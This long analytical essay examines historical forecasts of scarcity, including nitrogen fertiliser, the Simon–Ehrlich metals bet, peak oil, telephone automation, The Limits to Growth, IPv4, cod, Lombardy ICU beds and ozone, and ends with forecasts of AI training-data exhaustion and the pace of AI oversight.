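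After that, only higher yields could increase the wheat supply. Crookes calculated that farmers could get 20 bushels an acre if they spread 12 million tons of sodium nitrate a year. The main source was a desert in Chile, which exported roughly a tenth of that, and the deposits would not last. His speech therefore compared population growth with the supply of wheat land, and also the demand for fertiliser with a finite supply of nitrate.

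Crookes also proposed making nitrate from the nitrogen in the air. Nitrogen makes up 78% of the air, but wheat can't use it in that form because the two atoms in each molecule are bound very tightly. Crookes had split them himself with an electric flame. He estimated that cheap electricity from Niagara Falls could make nitrate for £5 a ton, when Chilean nitrate cost £7 10s, and he called on chemists to work on the problem.

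Fritz Haber found a better method in Germany. He combined nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia, which factories can turn into fertiliser. Heat speeds up the reaction, which is very slow when cold, but also breaks the ammonia apart. Haber used a pressure of about 200 atmospheres, which favours ammonia, and a metal catalyst, which let the reaction run at a lower temperature. He also removed the ammonia as it formed and sent the remaining gas through the reaction again. He had a working apparatus in 1909. Carl Bosch and his colleagues at the chemical company BASF then tested thousands of catalysts, designed steel vessels that the hydrogen would not crack, and opened a factory in 1913.

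That was fifteen years after the speech and eighteen before the date Crookes had given, but synthetic fertiliser did little to prevent the shortage he predicted for 1931. The world had a glut of wheat that year, at some of the lowest prices on record, largely because farmers in Canada, Argentina and Australia had ploughed more land than Crookes thought they could. Haber and Bosch's process became important for food mainly after the Second World War, and estimates of the share of humanity that now depends on it run from 40 to 50%. Crookes was wrong about the date and the land, but right that the world would eventually need nitrogen from the air.

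### Prices

Ehrlich's forecasts also led to the best-known test of whether prices relieve scarcity. The economist Julian Simon believed that people's reactions to higher prices would usually more than offset growing demand. In 1980 he offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper, letting his opponent choose the materials and any date more than a year away.

Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose five metals and a ten-year term. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each metal. If in September 1990 the basket was worth more than $1,000, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it was worth less, they would pay him.

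| Metal | Price per pound, 1980 | Price per pound, 1990, in 1980 dollars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | $1.02 | $0.83 | −19% |
| Chromium | $3.90 | $2.34 | −40% |
| Nickel | $3.15 | $3.04 | −4% |
| Tin | $8.72 | $2.44 | −72% |
| Tungsten | $14.66 | $6.30 | −57% |

Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07 in 1990 dollars. Consumer prices had risen about 58% since 1980, so the cheque was worth about $365 in 1980 money, or 36% of the original $1,000 stake. This matches the 36% fall in the basket's real value reported in *Luck or insight?* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020). With that much inflation, a 36% real fall left the basket still worth about $1,000 in ordinary dollars. Tin and chromium had lost value in ordinary dollars, so something else in the basket must have gained, and copper and nickel did. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) is therefore wrong to say that all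 five metals fell even before adjusting for inflation.

Substitution may explain part of the fall in metal prices. Telephone companies were replacing copper cable with glass fibre, and aluminium was replacing tin in cans. But metal prices were also high in 1980 after the boom of the 1970s, and a deep recession followed. Tin accounts for more than a third of Ehrlich's loss, and its price collapsed largely because an international agreement that had been supporting it ran out of money in 1985.

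In *Better lucky than good*, Emmett and Grabowski treat the wager as a short sale, in which Simon sold Ehrlich's basket and hoped to buy it back for less. On that view Simon took a strange risk, because he could win at most $1,000, if all the metals became worthless, while his losses had no limit. They argue that he should have insisted on as many materials as possible, since bad luck with one or two metals can change the outcome for a basket of five. Ehrlich would have lost on a more diverse basket too.

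Kiel and colleagues reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007, with the same metals and equal amounts of money in each. Ehrlich would have won 61% of the 98 bets, and the 1980s were among the 15 worst periods for him. With 25-year bets, he would have won 59%. They conclude that Simon was lucky, and that nobody should use his win as an argument against environmental regulation.

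An earlier comparison by McClintick and Emmett, which they cite, seems to contradict this. In it, Simon wins five of the twentieth century's ten decade-long bets by large margins, and also wins a bet on the whole century. Both results can be true if, for example, a metal's price rises 2% a year but drops 40% in one year out of every 25. Ehrlich would then win the 60% of ten-year bets that miss the drop, even though the price ends each 25-year cycle slightly lower than it began. The 98 bets also provide much less evidence than 98 separate bets would, because neighbouring ones share nine of their ten years.

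The size of the price changes is more informative than the number of wins. Ehrlich's average gain was 10.5% over ten years and 13.8% over 25, or 1% and 0.5% a year. American incomes per person grew about 2% a year over the same century, so an average worker could afford more metal at the end than at the start, even on figures that favour Ehrlich. Miners produced about thirty times as much copper in 2007 as in 1900. If supply had been unable to follow demand, prices would have risen far more during that increase. Simon was probably lucky in his decade, but the century's prices and output are still evidence against the supply premise for these metals.

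### New reserves

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, made a more careful forecast about oil in 1956. He started from the fact that a region contains a limited amount of oil. Yearly production begins at zero, rises, and must eventually return to zero, and the area under the curve equals all the oil the region will ever produce. If the curve is roughly symmetrical, production peaks when about half of that total has been pumped.

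The United States had produced about 52 billion barrels by then. Hubbert calculated that production would peak in about 1965 if the eventual total was 150 billion barrels, and in about 1970 if it was 200 billion. A third more oil would delay the peak by only five years, for the same reason that large discoveries do little to postpone a crossing when demand is growing fast.

American production did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and fell for most of the next four decades, to about 5 million in 2008. But when Hubbert applied the same method to the world, he expected production to peak in about 2000 at 12.5 billion barrels a year. The world produced more than twice that much in 2000, and output was still rising.

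The price of oil rose in the meantime. In 2000 the economist Zagros Madjd-Sadjadi bet a forester, David South, that it would fall from $30 a barrel to an inflation-adjusted $25 by 2010. It was at $81 when Madjd-Sadjadi paid up. Anyone who judged the supply premise by the price in 2010 would have sided with Hubbert.

But high oil prices also paid for a new kind of drilling. Geologists had long known that shale contains oil, but the rock is too dense for the oil to flow through. Drilling companies learned to turn the drill sideways, follow the layer of shale for a mile or more, and crack it with water and sand under high pressure. One Texas company had spent almost twenty years getting this to work for natural gas, with some help from government research. American oil production passed its 1970 level in 2018 and has since gone above 13 million barrels a day. The country has now pumped well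 over 200 billion barrels, more than Hubbert's larger estimate of what it would ever produce.

The weak point in Hubbert's forecast was its assumption that the total amount of recoverable oil is fixed. That total grows when the price of oil rises or companies' techniques improve. Hubbert could still reasonably say that he was right for 48 years, which is longer than most planners look ahead. During those years Americans made up the shortfall mainly by importing oil, which the world as a whole cannot do.

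### Automation of a human bottleneck

Human labour was the scarce resource in the early telephone system. A caller told an operator, nearly always a young woman, whom they wanted to reach, and she connected the call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. The table uses figures for the American industry from *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021).

| Year | Calls, millions | Employees | Employees per million calls |
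|---|---|---|---|
| 1902 | 5,071 | 78,752 | 15.5 |
| 1907 | 11,373 | 144,169 | 12.7 |
| 1917 | 21,846 | 262,629 | 12.0 |
| 1927 | 31,614 | 375,272 | 11.9 |
| 1937 | 33,618 | 333,162 | 9.9 |

The number of telephone calls doubled about every seven years between 1902 and 1917. Telephone companies met most of this growth by hiring, and some of it by increasing the number of calls each employee handled, before machines played much part.

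The management writer Drucker (1985) writes in *Innovation and Entrepreneurship* that in about 1909 a statistician at AT&T's Bell Telephone System projected the demand for operators and found that by 1925 or 1930 every American woman between 17 and 60 would have to work at a switchboard. Two years later, he says, Bell's engineers had put the first automatic switchboard into service.

Drucker gives no source, and much of the story is wrong. Almon Strowger, an undertaker, had invented an automatic switch in 1889. One of his systems was connecting calls in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892 (Price 2019, *Goodbye, Operator*). AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until 1919. The projection doesn't follow from the figures either. Employment in the industry grew fastest between 1902 and 1907, at about 13% a year. If that pace had continued until 1930 and every employee had been an operator, the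 companies would have needed 2.3 million people, and the United States had more than 30 million women of those ages.

The story may have a real source. Feigenbaum and Gross found a 1930 memorandum in AT&T's archives whose writer warned that, if growth continued, the company would within a few years need most of the young women in American cities. That is a much smaller group than the story's, and AT&T had begun to automate eleven years earlier. The warning still looks exaggerated, since the industry had about 190,000 operators in 1930 and the cities had several million young women. But AT&T was very particular about whom it hired, so it could run short of acceptable candidates long before it had hired most of them.

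A working machine existed for thirty years before the largest telephone company used it. Early tests at AT&T showed no real savings over human operators, who were fast and accurate and could also find a doctor, take a message or help a confused caller. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute much of the delay to how many other things depended on the operator. She timed the calls and wrote the tickets for billing. Directories listed an exchange by name, which a caller could say aloud but not dial, until someone thought of printing letters beside the numbers on the dial. AT&T also needed new telephones, buildings, accounts and maintenance crews. It had to get permission from regulators to change its prices and teach the public to dial.

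Their model shows why a partial change can be worse than none. Switching takes part in every other activity, such as billing. Automating one of the two tasks in an activity cuts its cost by α/2, and there is a further saving of β if both tasks use the same technology, whether manual or automatic. An activity with a basic cost of 1 then costs:

- 1 − β if both tasks are manual
- 1 − α/2 if only switching is automatic
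- 1 − α − β if both are automatic

If α = 0.2 and β = 0.15, a company that replaces only the switch raises its costs from 0.85 to 0.90, so it loses money even if the machine is free. Changing everything lowers its costs to 0.65, but the company then has to pay for all the changes.

Size explains much of the remaining delay. Among Q subscribers there are Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. If the cost of manual service grows with the number of possible connections, then a city with ten times as many subscribers saves about a hundred times as much from automation. Of the 50 largest cities in Feigenbaum and Gross's sample, 98% had at least some automatic switching by 1940. Outside the largest 500 the share was 7%. AT&T replaced its last manual exchange in 1978, on an island with about 2,000 inhabitants. (Strowger's machines had started out in small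 towns, but there the attraction was a service that ran all night without staff.)

Even cities that automated still needed operators, because machines took over local calls first and people still handled long-distance calls and enquiries. Feigenbaum and Gross say that the change to dialling cut a city's operators by nearly half, although the coefficient in their table, −0.44 on a logarithmic scale, corresponds to a cut of about 36%. For thirty years, automation only slowed the growth in the number of operators nationwide, which Price reports rose from about 178,000 in 1920 to 342,000 in the middle of the century, before falling to 40,000 by 1984.

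The two accounts differ on what pushed AT&T to automate. Price thinks it was probably the jump in wages around the First World War. Feigenbaum and Gross stress the growing complexity of large exchanges, and find that cities with tighter markets for young women's labour did not automate sooner. AT&T's own engineers complained about both wages and complexity. Comparing cities can't rule out wages, because if pay rose everywhere at once, it would have pushed the whole company to automate without making some cities go first.

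### The conditions for an escape

In each of these cases somebody noticed the shortage coming, through prices for metals and oil, through wages and slow connections for telephones, and through failed harvests and a humiliating dependence on American grain in India. But many things that people use up have no price. After Ehrlich lost the wager, he and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet that 15 trends would get worse over ten years. The trends included the area of tropical forest, the supply of firewood, and carbon dioxide in the air, which nobody was charged for emitting. Simon refused, saying it was like betting on the state of the running track when he had predicted faster runners. He had a point about some of the items, since less cropland per person can simply mean better yields, but he would have lost on 11 of the 15.

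The remedies also took a long time.

| Case | Start | Result | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | Crookes's warning, 1898 | First ammonia factory, 1913 | 15 |
| Wheat yields | Borlaug starts work in Mexico, 1944 | Record harvest in India, 1968 | 24 |
| American oil | Production peaks, 1970 | Production passes the old peak, 2018 | 48 |
| Telephone switching | Strowger's invention, 1889 | 60% of Bell telephones on dial, 1940 | 51 |

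Some of these advances arrived only just in time. BASF's factory opened less than a year before the First World War. During the war, the British navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate when it needed nitrogen for explosives as well as crops. India got through 1966 and 1967 on imported wheat while the new seed was still spreading.

Whether a delay matters depends on how fast the other quantity is growing. World population grew by about half while Borlaug was developing his wheat and getting it into Indian fields. METR first estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can do doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would double about 26 times in the fifteen years that the nitrogen remedy took. Remedies this slow would be useless against growth that fast. For oversight of AI to keep up, people will need methods they can develop and put to use within months. Software can sometimes meet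 that standard, but the telephone case is a reason for caution, because most of the delay came after the machine had been invented.

A substitute must also be physically possible. Crookes knew his substitute was possible because he had already made nitrogen burn. Plants also need phosphorus, and no other element can take its place, so the only options are to find more, waste less or recycle it. After a scare about phosphate supplies in the late 2000s, the US Geological Survey raised its estimate of Morocco's reserves almost ninefold. There was no way around the limit on births, which the 1960 population forecast ignored.

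Finally, somebody has to gain by providing the remedy. BASF sold fertiliser, and American landowners usually own the oil under their land and can profit from letting a company drill. Companies had little to gain from breeding wheat like Borlaug's, because farmers could save seed from each harvest and would need to buy it only once. The Rockefeller Foundation and several governments paid for the work instead. Much of Africa gained far less from the Green Revolution, because its farmers grew other crops, often without irrigation, and could seldom afford fertiliser. Cereal yields south of the Sahara are still well under half the world average.

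The cod off Newfoundland had a market price, but no fishing company gained by leaving fish for its rivals to catch. Trawlers with sonar kept finding the remaining shoals, so catches held up while the stock collapsed. By the time Canada closed the fishery in 1992, about 1% of the spawning fish were left.

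## Whether a shortfall becomes a catastrophe

People get through most shortages. When a shortage becomes a collapse, as it did for Newfoundland's cod, it is often because people exceeded the limit for years and damaged what they depended on. Donella Meadows and her colleagues at MIT built this idea into World3, a computer model they described in *The Limits to Growth* in 1972. The Club of Rome, an international group of business people, scientists and officials, commissioned the study.

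### How World3 produces a collapse

World3 links population, industrial capital, food, non-renewable resources and pollution through about a hundred causal relationships. More people have more children, and factories make the machines for more factories, so population and industry grow exponentially until something stops them. The model also contains long delays, so growth stops too late.

Meadows's team illustrated the delays with DDT, an insecticide that drifts into the sea and builds up in fish. In their simulation, the world began to cut DDT use in 1970 and stopped in 2000. The amount in fish kept rising for more than ten years after the cuts began, and it returned to its 1970 level only in 1995.

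A delay does little harm when things change slowly. If a quantity doubles every T years, and people manage to stop it D years after it passes a limit, it ends up at 2^(D/T) times the limit. With a delay of 20 years:

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Final size, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years | 1.1 |
| 2% | 35 years | 1.5 |
| 5% | 14 years | 2.7 |
| 10% | 7 years | 7.2 |

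A quantity that overshoots its limit might fall back only to that limit. It falls further if the overshoot has lowered the limit. Deer without predators can eat a range so bare that the soil washes away. A range that could have fed 100 deer indefinitely might feed only 40 after a few years with 200 on it.

In the model's "standard run", people go on behaving as they did between 1900 and 1970, and the shortage is of resources. The run assumes enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. But if use grows by 4% a year, Bartlett's formula for the lifetime of a stock gives 60 years, and doubling the supply would extend that to 76.

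In the model, industry begins to shrink well before resources run out. *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner, 2014) reports that extraction takes 5% of the model's capital while more than half of the original resources remain, but half of all capital when 30% remain. A simplified example shows why this shrinks industry. Suppose 7% of the capital stock wears out each year, and new investment would equal 10% of the stock if extraction needed no capital. When extraction takes half of all capital, investment falls to 5% of the stock, which is too little to replace what wears out.

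| Share of capital used for extraction | New capital per year | Growth of capital stock |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | +2.5% |
| 30% | 7% | 0 |
| 50% | 5% | −2% |
| 70% | 3% | −4% |

As capital shrinks, farms get less fertiliser and hospitals less equipment. Turner reports that in the standard run, industrial output per person drops steeply from about 2015 and the death rate rises from about 2020. Population falls by half a billion per decade from about 2030, and living standards fall to near early twentieth-century levels.

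Meadows's team also tried more hopeful assumptions. When they doubled the resources, pollution ended growth instead. When they added recycling and cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter, food ran short. Higher farm yields and perfect birth control did not prevent a collapse before 2100 either. They concluded that technology only lets growth continue until it reaches the next limit.

That conclusion depends heavily on how the model represents technology. In these runs pollution control improves once, by a fixed factor, while industry keeps growing by a percentage every year. A fourfold improvement offsets two doublings of output, which take 28 years at 5% growth. Malthus's table likewise compared a series that kept doubling with one that did not.

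### Fifty years of comparisons with data

Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, found that data for 1970 to 2000 fitted the standard run better than the alternatives. He got the same result in 2014 with another decade of data. Turner also tested the claim, which More repeats, that changing three parameters by 10% averts the collapse, and found that the changes only delayed it.

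In *Update to Limits to Growth*, Herrington (2021) compared data on ten variables with four runs of the 2004 version of the model and counted how often each run came closest to the data. A tie counted for every run involved.

| Run | Assumptions | Outcome | Closest fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Past behaviour continues | Collapse from lack of resources | 4 |
| Double resources | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
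| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and very fast technical progress | Moderate decline | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same, plus a change in society's priorities | Stable population and high welfare | 3 |

In the comprehensive technology run, technology improves every year, by 4%, instead of only once, and there is no collapse. This supports the suspicion that much of the 1972 result depended on how the model treated technology.

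The four runs hardly differ before 2020. On human welfare, for example, all four were within 4% of the real figure. A close match up to that date is evidence that the model gets the growth phase roughly right, but it can't show which decline, if any, will follow. Herrington called her results inconclusive on whether a collapse is coming. In the Club of Rome book, Meadows's team had claimed validity for each graph only up to the point where growth ends. They didn't know how people would behave in a collapse, so they hadn't tried to model it.

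A more recent attempt has the same problem. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the model's parameters to fit five decades of data and got a collapse starting between 2024 and 2030. They warn that the model is "only valid for the rising edge". Their best fit also lengthened the delay before pollution does harm from 20 years to more than 110, which suggests that the data provide little information about that delay.

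The dates in the standard run have not matched events well so far. When Turner named 2015 as the start of the downturn, the economist Quiggin (2014), in *Is global collapse imminent?*, described this as "a pretty big call". World industrial output per person is higher now than it was then. The death rate rose in 2020, as in the run, but the cause was a pandemic, which Meadows's team had explicitly left out. The rate has since fallen.

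In 1972 the team said that exact timing meant nothing. Their 1992 sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, was bolder and gave collapse "within another few decades" as the most likely result of carrying on unchanged. Nobody can yet check the claim they made with most confidence, that growth will stop before 2100 unless something important changes. The model's good record is not evidence for the harm premise, because that premise depends on the half of the curve that has not yet been tested.

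### Internet addresses

Some smaller systems have already reached their limits, including IPv4, the internet's original address system. Each address has 32 binary digits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers knew by the early 1990s that this would be too few. They designed a replacement, IPv6, with 128 digits, but most networks were slow to adopt it.

IPv4 addresses ran out more or less as expected. NRO's *IPv6 adoption at critical phase* (3 February 2011) officially announced that the central pool had none left to give to the five regional registries. Demand had overtaken a fixed supply and IPv6, the planned substitute, wasn't ready, yet most internet users never noticed.

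Sharing addresses met much of the demand for them. A home router gives each phone and laptop a private address. When a device sends data out, the router replaces the private address with its own public one and adds a port number, which it uses to send replies to the right device. There are 65,536 port numbers, so one public address can serve many devices at once.

A market also moved unused addresses to people who wanted them. Many addresses were unused because early users had received far more than they needed. Geoff Huston, now chief scientist at the Asia-Pacific registry, had complained in 1994 that the pool was poorly managed, as he recalls in *IPv4 address markets* (2021). In 2011 Microsoft bought about 667,000 addresses from Nortel, a bankrupt telecoms company, for $11.25 each. In 2024 buyers acquired 30 million addresses, while registries handed out only 1.2 million (Huston, *What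 happened to IP Addresses in 2024?*, 2025). Prices peaked in early 2022 and then fell. CircleID's *IPv4 Market Update* (2025) shows the price of large blocks dropping from nearly $33 per address to below $15 between January and September 2025.

The supply of IPv4 addresses didn't stop all at once either. RIPE NCC's *IPv4 Exhaustion* (2011) lists about 75 million addresses that the European registry still had in reserve, plus a final block with its own rules.

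The shortage did force new companies to buy addresses that older ones got almost free, and sharing addresses has made it harder to run a server at home or trace a criminal. CircleID's *The Internet's Address Crisis* (2026) reports Huston's warning that sharing may not scale forever and that the network could fragment. So far, though, each additional device has only slightly increased the number of devices sharing an address.

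### Northern cod

Twenty years before Canada closed the Newfoundland cod fishery, the Club of Rome book listed Atlantic cod among the species becoming scarce. More specific warnings came later. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters out to 200 miles, and government scientists expected the stock to recover. But inshore fishermen, who wait for the cod to come near the coast, saw their catches shrink during the 1980s. In 1986 their association commissioned a review from three biologists, who concluded that the government was overestimating the stock.

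The official estimates combined two kinds of data. A research ship trawled at randomly chosen places each autumn, and its results were unbiased but very noisy. The commercial trawlers' catch per hour was much steadier but misleading, because the remaining cod gathered in dense shoals that trawlers could still find.

Suppose, for example, that officials want the fleet to take a fifth of the fish each year, and the stock has fallen from 100 to 20. The survey correctly gives 20, but catch per hour hasn't changed, which suggests the stock is still 100. An official who averages the two estimates gets 60 and sets a quota of 12, which is 60% of the actual stock instead of the intended 20%. Later assessments of northern cod found that the fleet had been taking more than twice the intended share.

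In 1989 the government's scientists recognised the error and advised a catch of 125,000 tonnes. The fisheries minister, faced with the loss of thousands of jobs, allowed 235,000. An independent panel urged deeper cuts in 1990. The fishery closed in July 1992, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. Over the next decade the province's population fell by roughly a tenth. Some scientists also blame unusually cold water, but Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that overfishing was enough to explain the collapse.

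The closure was supposed to last two years but lasted 32. The government ended it in 2024 and set a quota of 18,000 tonnes, compared with 266,000 in 1988. In the terms of *The Limits to Growth*, overshooting the limit had lowered it.

### Intensive-care beds in Lombardy

In Lombardy, demand for intensive care grew much faster than anyone could respond. Doctors in Codogno identified the first local case of Covid-19 on 20 February 2020. The region had about 720 intensive-care beds, but 85 to 90% were normally full in winter, leaving about 70 to 110 free. Covid patients filled 106 beds on 1 March, about 360 on 7 March and about 730 on 14 March.

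During the first week of March the number of patients doubled about every three and a half days. At that pace, a region that doubles its beds gains three and a half days. Hospitals converted operating theatres and wards, and by early April they had nearly 1,400 Covid patients in intensive care, but they could not keep ahead of demand.

The delay between infection and intensive care made matters worse. It was typically about two weeks, long enough for admissions to double four times. If infections were growing as fast as admissions, by the time the spare beds were full, enough people had already caught the virus to fill about sixteen times as many beds. The government locked down the region on 8 March, and the number of patients in intensive care kept rising for almost four more weeks.

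Nearly three times as many people as usual died in Lombardy that March, and more than six times as many in the province of Bergamo. The shortage of intensive-care beds caused only part of this harm, since about half of the patients who got a bed also died. But patients who can't breathe can't wait for a bed, so doctors had to choose whom to treat.

### Scoring a warning that people heeded

Sometimes people do act in time, and then a good forecast can look like a false alarm.

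In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. A few countries banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s. In 1985 British scientists reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Two years later 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them to halve their use of CFCs and later to end it. Production has since fallen by about 99%, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone hole to close in the 2060s.

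The warning about the ozone layer should be judged by what would have happened if people had gone on releasing CFCs. Judged only by what did happen, it would seem wrong, because most of the ozone layer is still there. Nobody can observe the world the warning described, but Paul Newman and colleagues simulated it in 2009, using a model of the atmosphere in which CFC production grew by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and two-thirds by 2065.

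The chemistry behind this estimate is fairly reliable, because scientists can check the same kind of model against the ozone losses and recovery that happened. The assumed 3% growth is less certain, because CFC sales might have levelled off for some other reason. Governments would also probably have acted at some point as skin cancers increased. The simulation is therefore a good way to judge whether the warning was true, but it exaggerates how much good the warning did. Measuring that benefit would require comparing the real world with one in which people acted later.

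The warning was also partly wrong. Nobody had predicted a hole over Antarctica, because the models left out chemical reactions on the surface of ice clouds. Molina and Rowland deserve credit mainly for identifying the mechanism and the direction of change, and less for predicting when and where it would happen.

A forecaster who was simply wrong can also use "people listened" as an excuse. The excuse holds only if the forecast depended on inaction. Ehrlich can't use it for the famines he predicted for the 1970s, because he said they would happen whatever anyone did. People must also have done roughly what the warning called for. Of Herrington's four runs, the one in which society changes its priorities matched the data least often, so if the world avoids a collapse, it will be hard to credit the advice in *The Limits to Growth*.

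The response must also have come early enough to affect the outcome. On 7 March 2020, after 556 admissions to intensive care, doctors in Lombardy projected that the total by 20 March would be 869 if growth was linear and 14,542 if it was exponential. The actual total was about 1,600 by 18 March. Most patients who reached intensive care by 20 March had caught the virus before the lockdown began, so the lockdown probably explains little of the gap between the exponential forecast and the actual total. School closures in late February and people's own caution probably explain some of it. Full hospitals also explain some, because they could not admit everyone who needed a bed. Even so, the exponential forecast would probably have been much too high without a lockdown.

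### What made some crossings harmful

| Case | Time to react | Signal | Damage | Partial failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses | About 20 years | Exact count of addresses left | Easy to repair | More sharing, higher prices |
| Northern cod | Several years | Catch rates stayed high | Lasted over 30 years | Good catches until near the end |
| Lombardy's beds | Three weeks | Two weeks late | Deaths | Some extra beds, then patients went without |
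| Ozone layer | Decades | Direct measurements | Slow to repair | Gradual thinning, except over Antarctica |

These are four well-known cases, not a random sample, so the table can help identify what to look for in a new case but can't show how often crossings do harm. No single feature determines whether a crossing becomes a catastrophe. The ozone layer will take most of a century to recover, but people prevented most of the damage. Cod declined over years, which would have been enough time to act if fishery managers had known how many fish there were.

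Fast growth and poor signals are harmful for the same reason, which is that both allow more doublings during the delay before a response. This is the main reason to worry about fast growth in AI. A new law or safety standard might easily take two years. In that time, the length of tasks AI systems can do would grow elevenfold at METR's original doubling time of seven months. It would grow almost 300-fold at the faster pace METR measured for models since 2024, if the trend lasted that long. Rules written for the systems of two years earlier could then be badly out of date, although longer tasks do no harm in themselves.

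When a system fails gradually, it does less harm and gives people a warning. The rising price of internet addresses prompted companies to start sharing them before anyone lost a connection. Cod fishers had no such warning, because their boats kept coming home full.

When the damage can't be undone, people may have to act before they are sure. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while scientists were still flying a research plane through the ozone hole to find out whether chlorine was the cause.

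## Computing power against training data

The argument that AI progress will stall for lack of training text is old enough to compare with what has happened since. For years, each new generation of language models was trained on several times as much text as the one before.

### The forecast of 2022

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) estimated when training sets would use up the available text. The largest training sets of the time held about 2 trillion words and had been doubling roughly every 16 months. The paper put the world's stock of high-quality text at about 9 trillion words, growing by 4 or 5% a year. It projected that developers would probably use all of it before 2026, with a middle estimate of 2024. Low-quality text, which includes most of what people post online, would run out between 2030 and 2050.

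The estimate of 9 trillion was based on the mix of sources that developers were already using. Books, scientific papers and computer code made up 30 to 50% of the best-known training sets, and web pages and similar sources made up most of the rest. The estimate started from the total of the world's digital books, papers and code, and it assumed that these would keep the same share. With this method, a shortage of books also limits how many web pages count, however many good ones there are.

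By that definition, the forecast came true on time. A token, the unit in which language models read text, is about 0.8 of an English word, so 9 trillion words is about 11 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. But Meta had not run out of text, and a year later it used twice as many tokens for Llama 4.

### Why the date moved to 2028

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028, for two reasons. Guilherme Penedo and colleagues had shown in 2023 that carefully filtered web pages alone can train a better model than hand-picked collections do, which raised the estimated stock of good text about fivefold. Other researchers had found that models can usefully be trained on the same text several times, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five.

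Together these changes raise the old estimate from about 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion. The new estimate was higher, at 300 trillion, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It measures an "effective" stock, which counts a text once for each time a model can usefully train on it.

So the stock grew thirtyfold and the date moved by only four years. The crossing-date formula shows why. The revised paper by Villalobos and colleagues uses a stock nearer 400 trillion, and has training sets growing 2.4 times a year. Starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion in 2024,

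T = ln(400/15) / ln 2.4 = 3.28 / 0.875 = 3.75 years

which gives early 2028. Using 300 trillion instead brings the date forward by four months. Counting the new text that people write, at a growth rate below 10% a year, delays it by less than six months. Ten times as much text would buy ln 10 / ln 2.4, or 2.6 years.

The table gives the number of years from 2024 to the crossing for other stocks and growth rates. The highest rate, 3.7 times a year, is Epoch AI's figure for language datasets in general.

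| Growth of training sets per year | 100 trillion tokens | 400 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 4,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.7 | 8.1 | 10.4 | 13.8 |
| 2.4 times | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| 3.7 times | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

The growth rate of training datasets could affect the date of the crossing more than the amount of text available, which has been the subject of most of the public argument. If datasets grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, the tenfold uncertainty about the stock of text changes the date by less than three years, while a slowdown to a factor of 1.5 would delay it by more than four.

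### Smaller models and more text

The 2028 date also rests on the assumption that developers train the best model they can for a given training budget, which takes about 20 tokens of text for each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Many developers instead overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text. The resulting model is slightly worse but costs less to run. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on over 200 tokens per parameter, about ten times the assumed ratio.

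Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. If a developer overtrains by a factor k, so that D = 20kN, then a budget of C operations calls for

D = √(20kC/6)

The text needed therefore rises with the square root of k. Overtraining fivefold takes 2.2 times as much text, and overtraining a hundredfold takes ten times as much. Epoch AI finds that training compute grows about fivefold a year, so the ideal amount of text grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year. Fivefold overtraining therefore brings the crossing forward by one year, and hundredfold overtraining by almost three. These shifts are consistent with the dates Villalobos and colleagues calculated, 2027 and 2025.

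Under the same formula, a run of 5 × 10^28 operations with no overtraining would use 400 trillion tokens. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Growing a hundredfold from there at five times a year would take 2.9 years, which again gives 2028, so computing power was still on schedule in 2025.

A developer who has run out of text can also do the opposite and enlarge the model alone. In the usual formula, the model's prediction error has an unavoidable part, a part that shrinks with more parameters and a part that shrinks with more text:

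L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

At the ideal balance between model size and text, the error due to limited model size and the error due to limited text are about equal. An endlessly large model would remove the first but leave the second unchanged. A balanced model would reach the same total error by halving both. With the exponents that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 (0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for text), that takes about 8 times the parameters and 12 times the text, or roughly 90 times the computing power. Villalobos and colleagues also put the possible gain at around a hundredfold, after which progress levels off. Running out of text would therefore slow progress over a long and expensive period.

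### The claims that data had run out

The forecasters did not expect AI progress to stop. In their 2022 summary, *Will we run out of ML data?*, they called their own assumptions "unrealistic", because trends might change and developers might learn to do more with less data. In their 2024 paper, they predicted that demand for text would outgrow the supply, and thought that progress beyond 2030 would need new methods, such as synthetic data (text that AI models write), learning from images and video, or learning more from each page. They reasoned that money would go into these methods as text became scarce, and wrote, "we expect such efforts to succeed".

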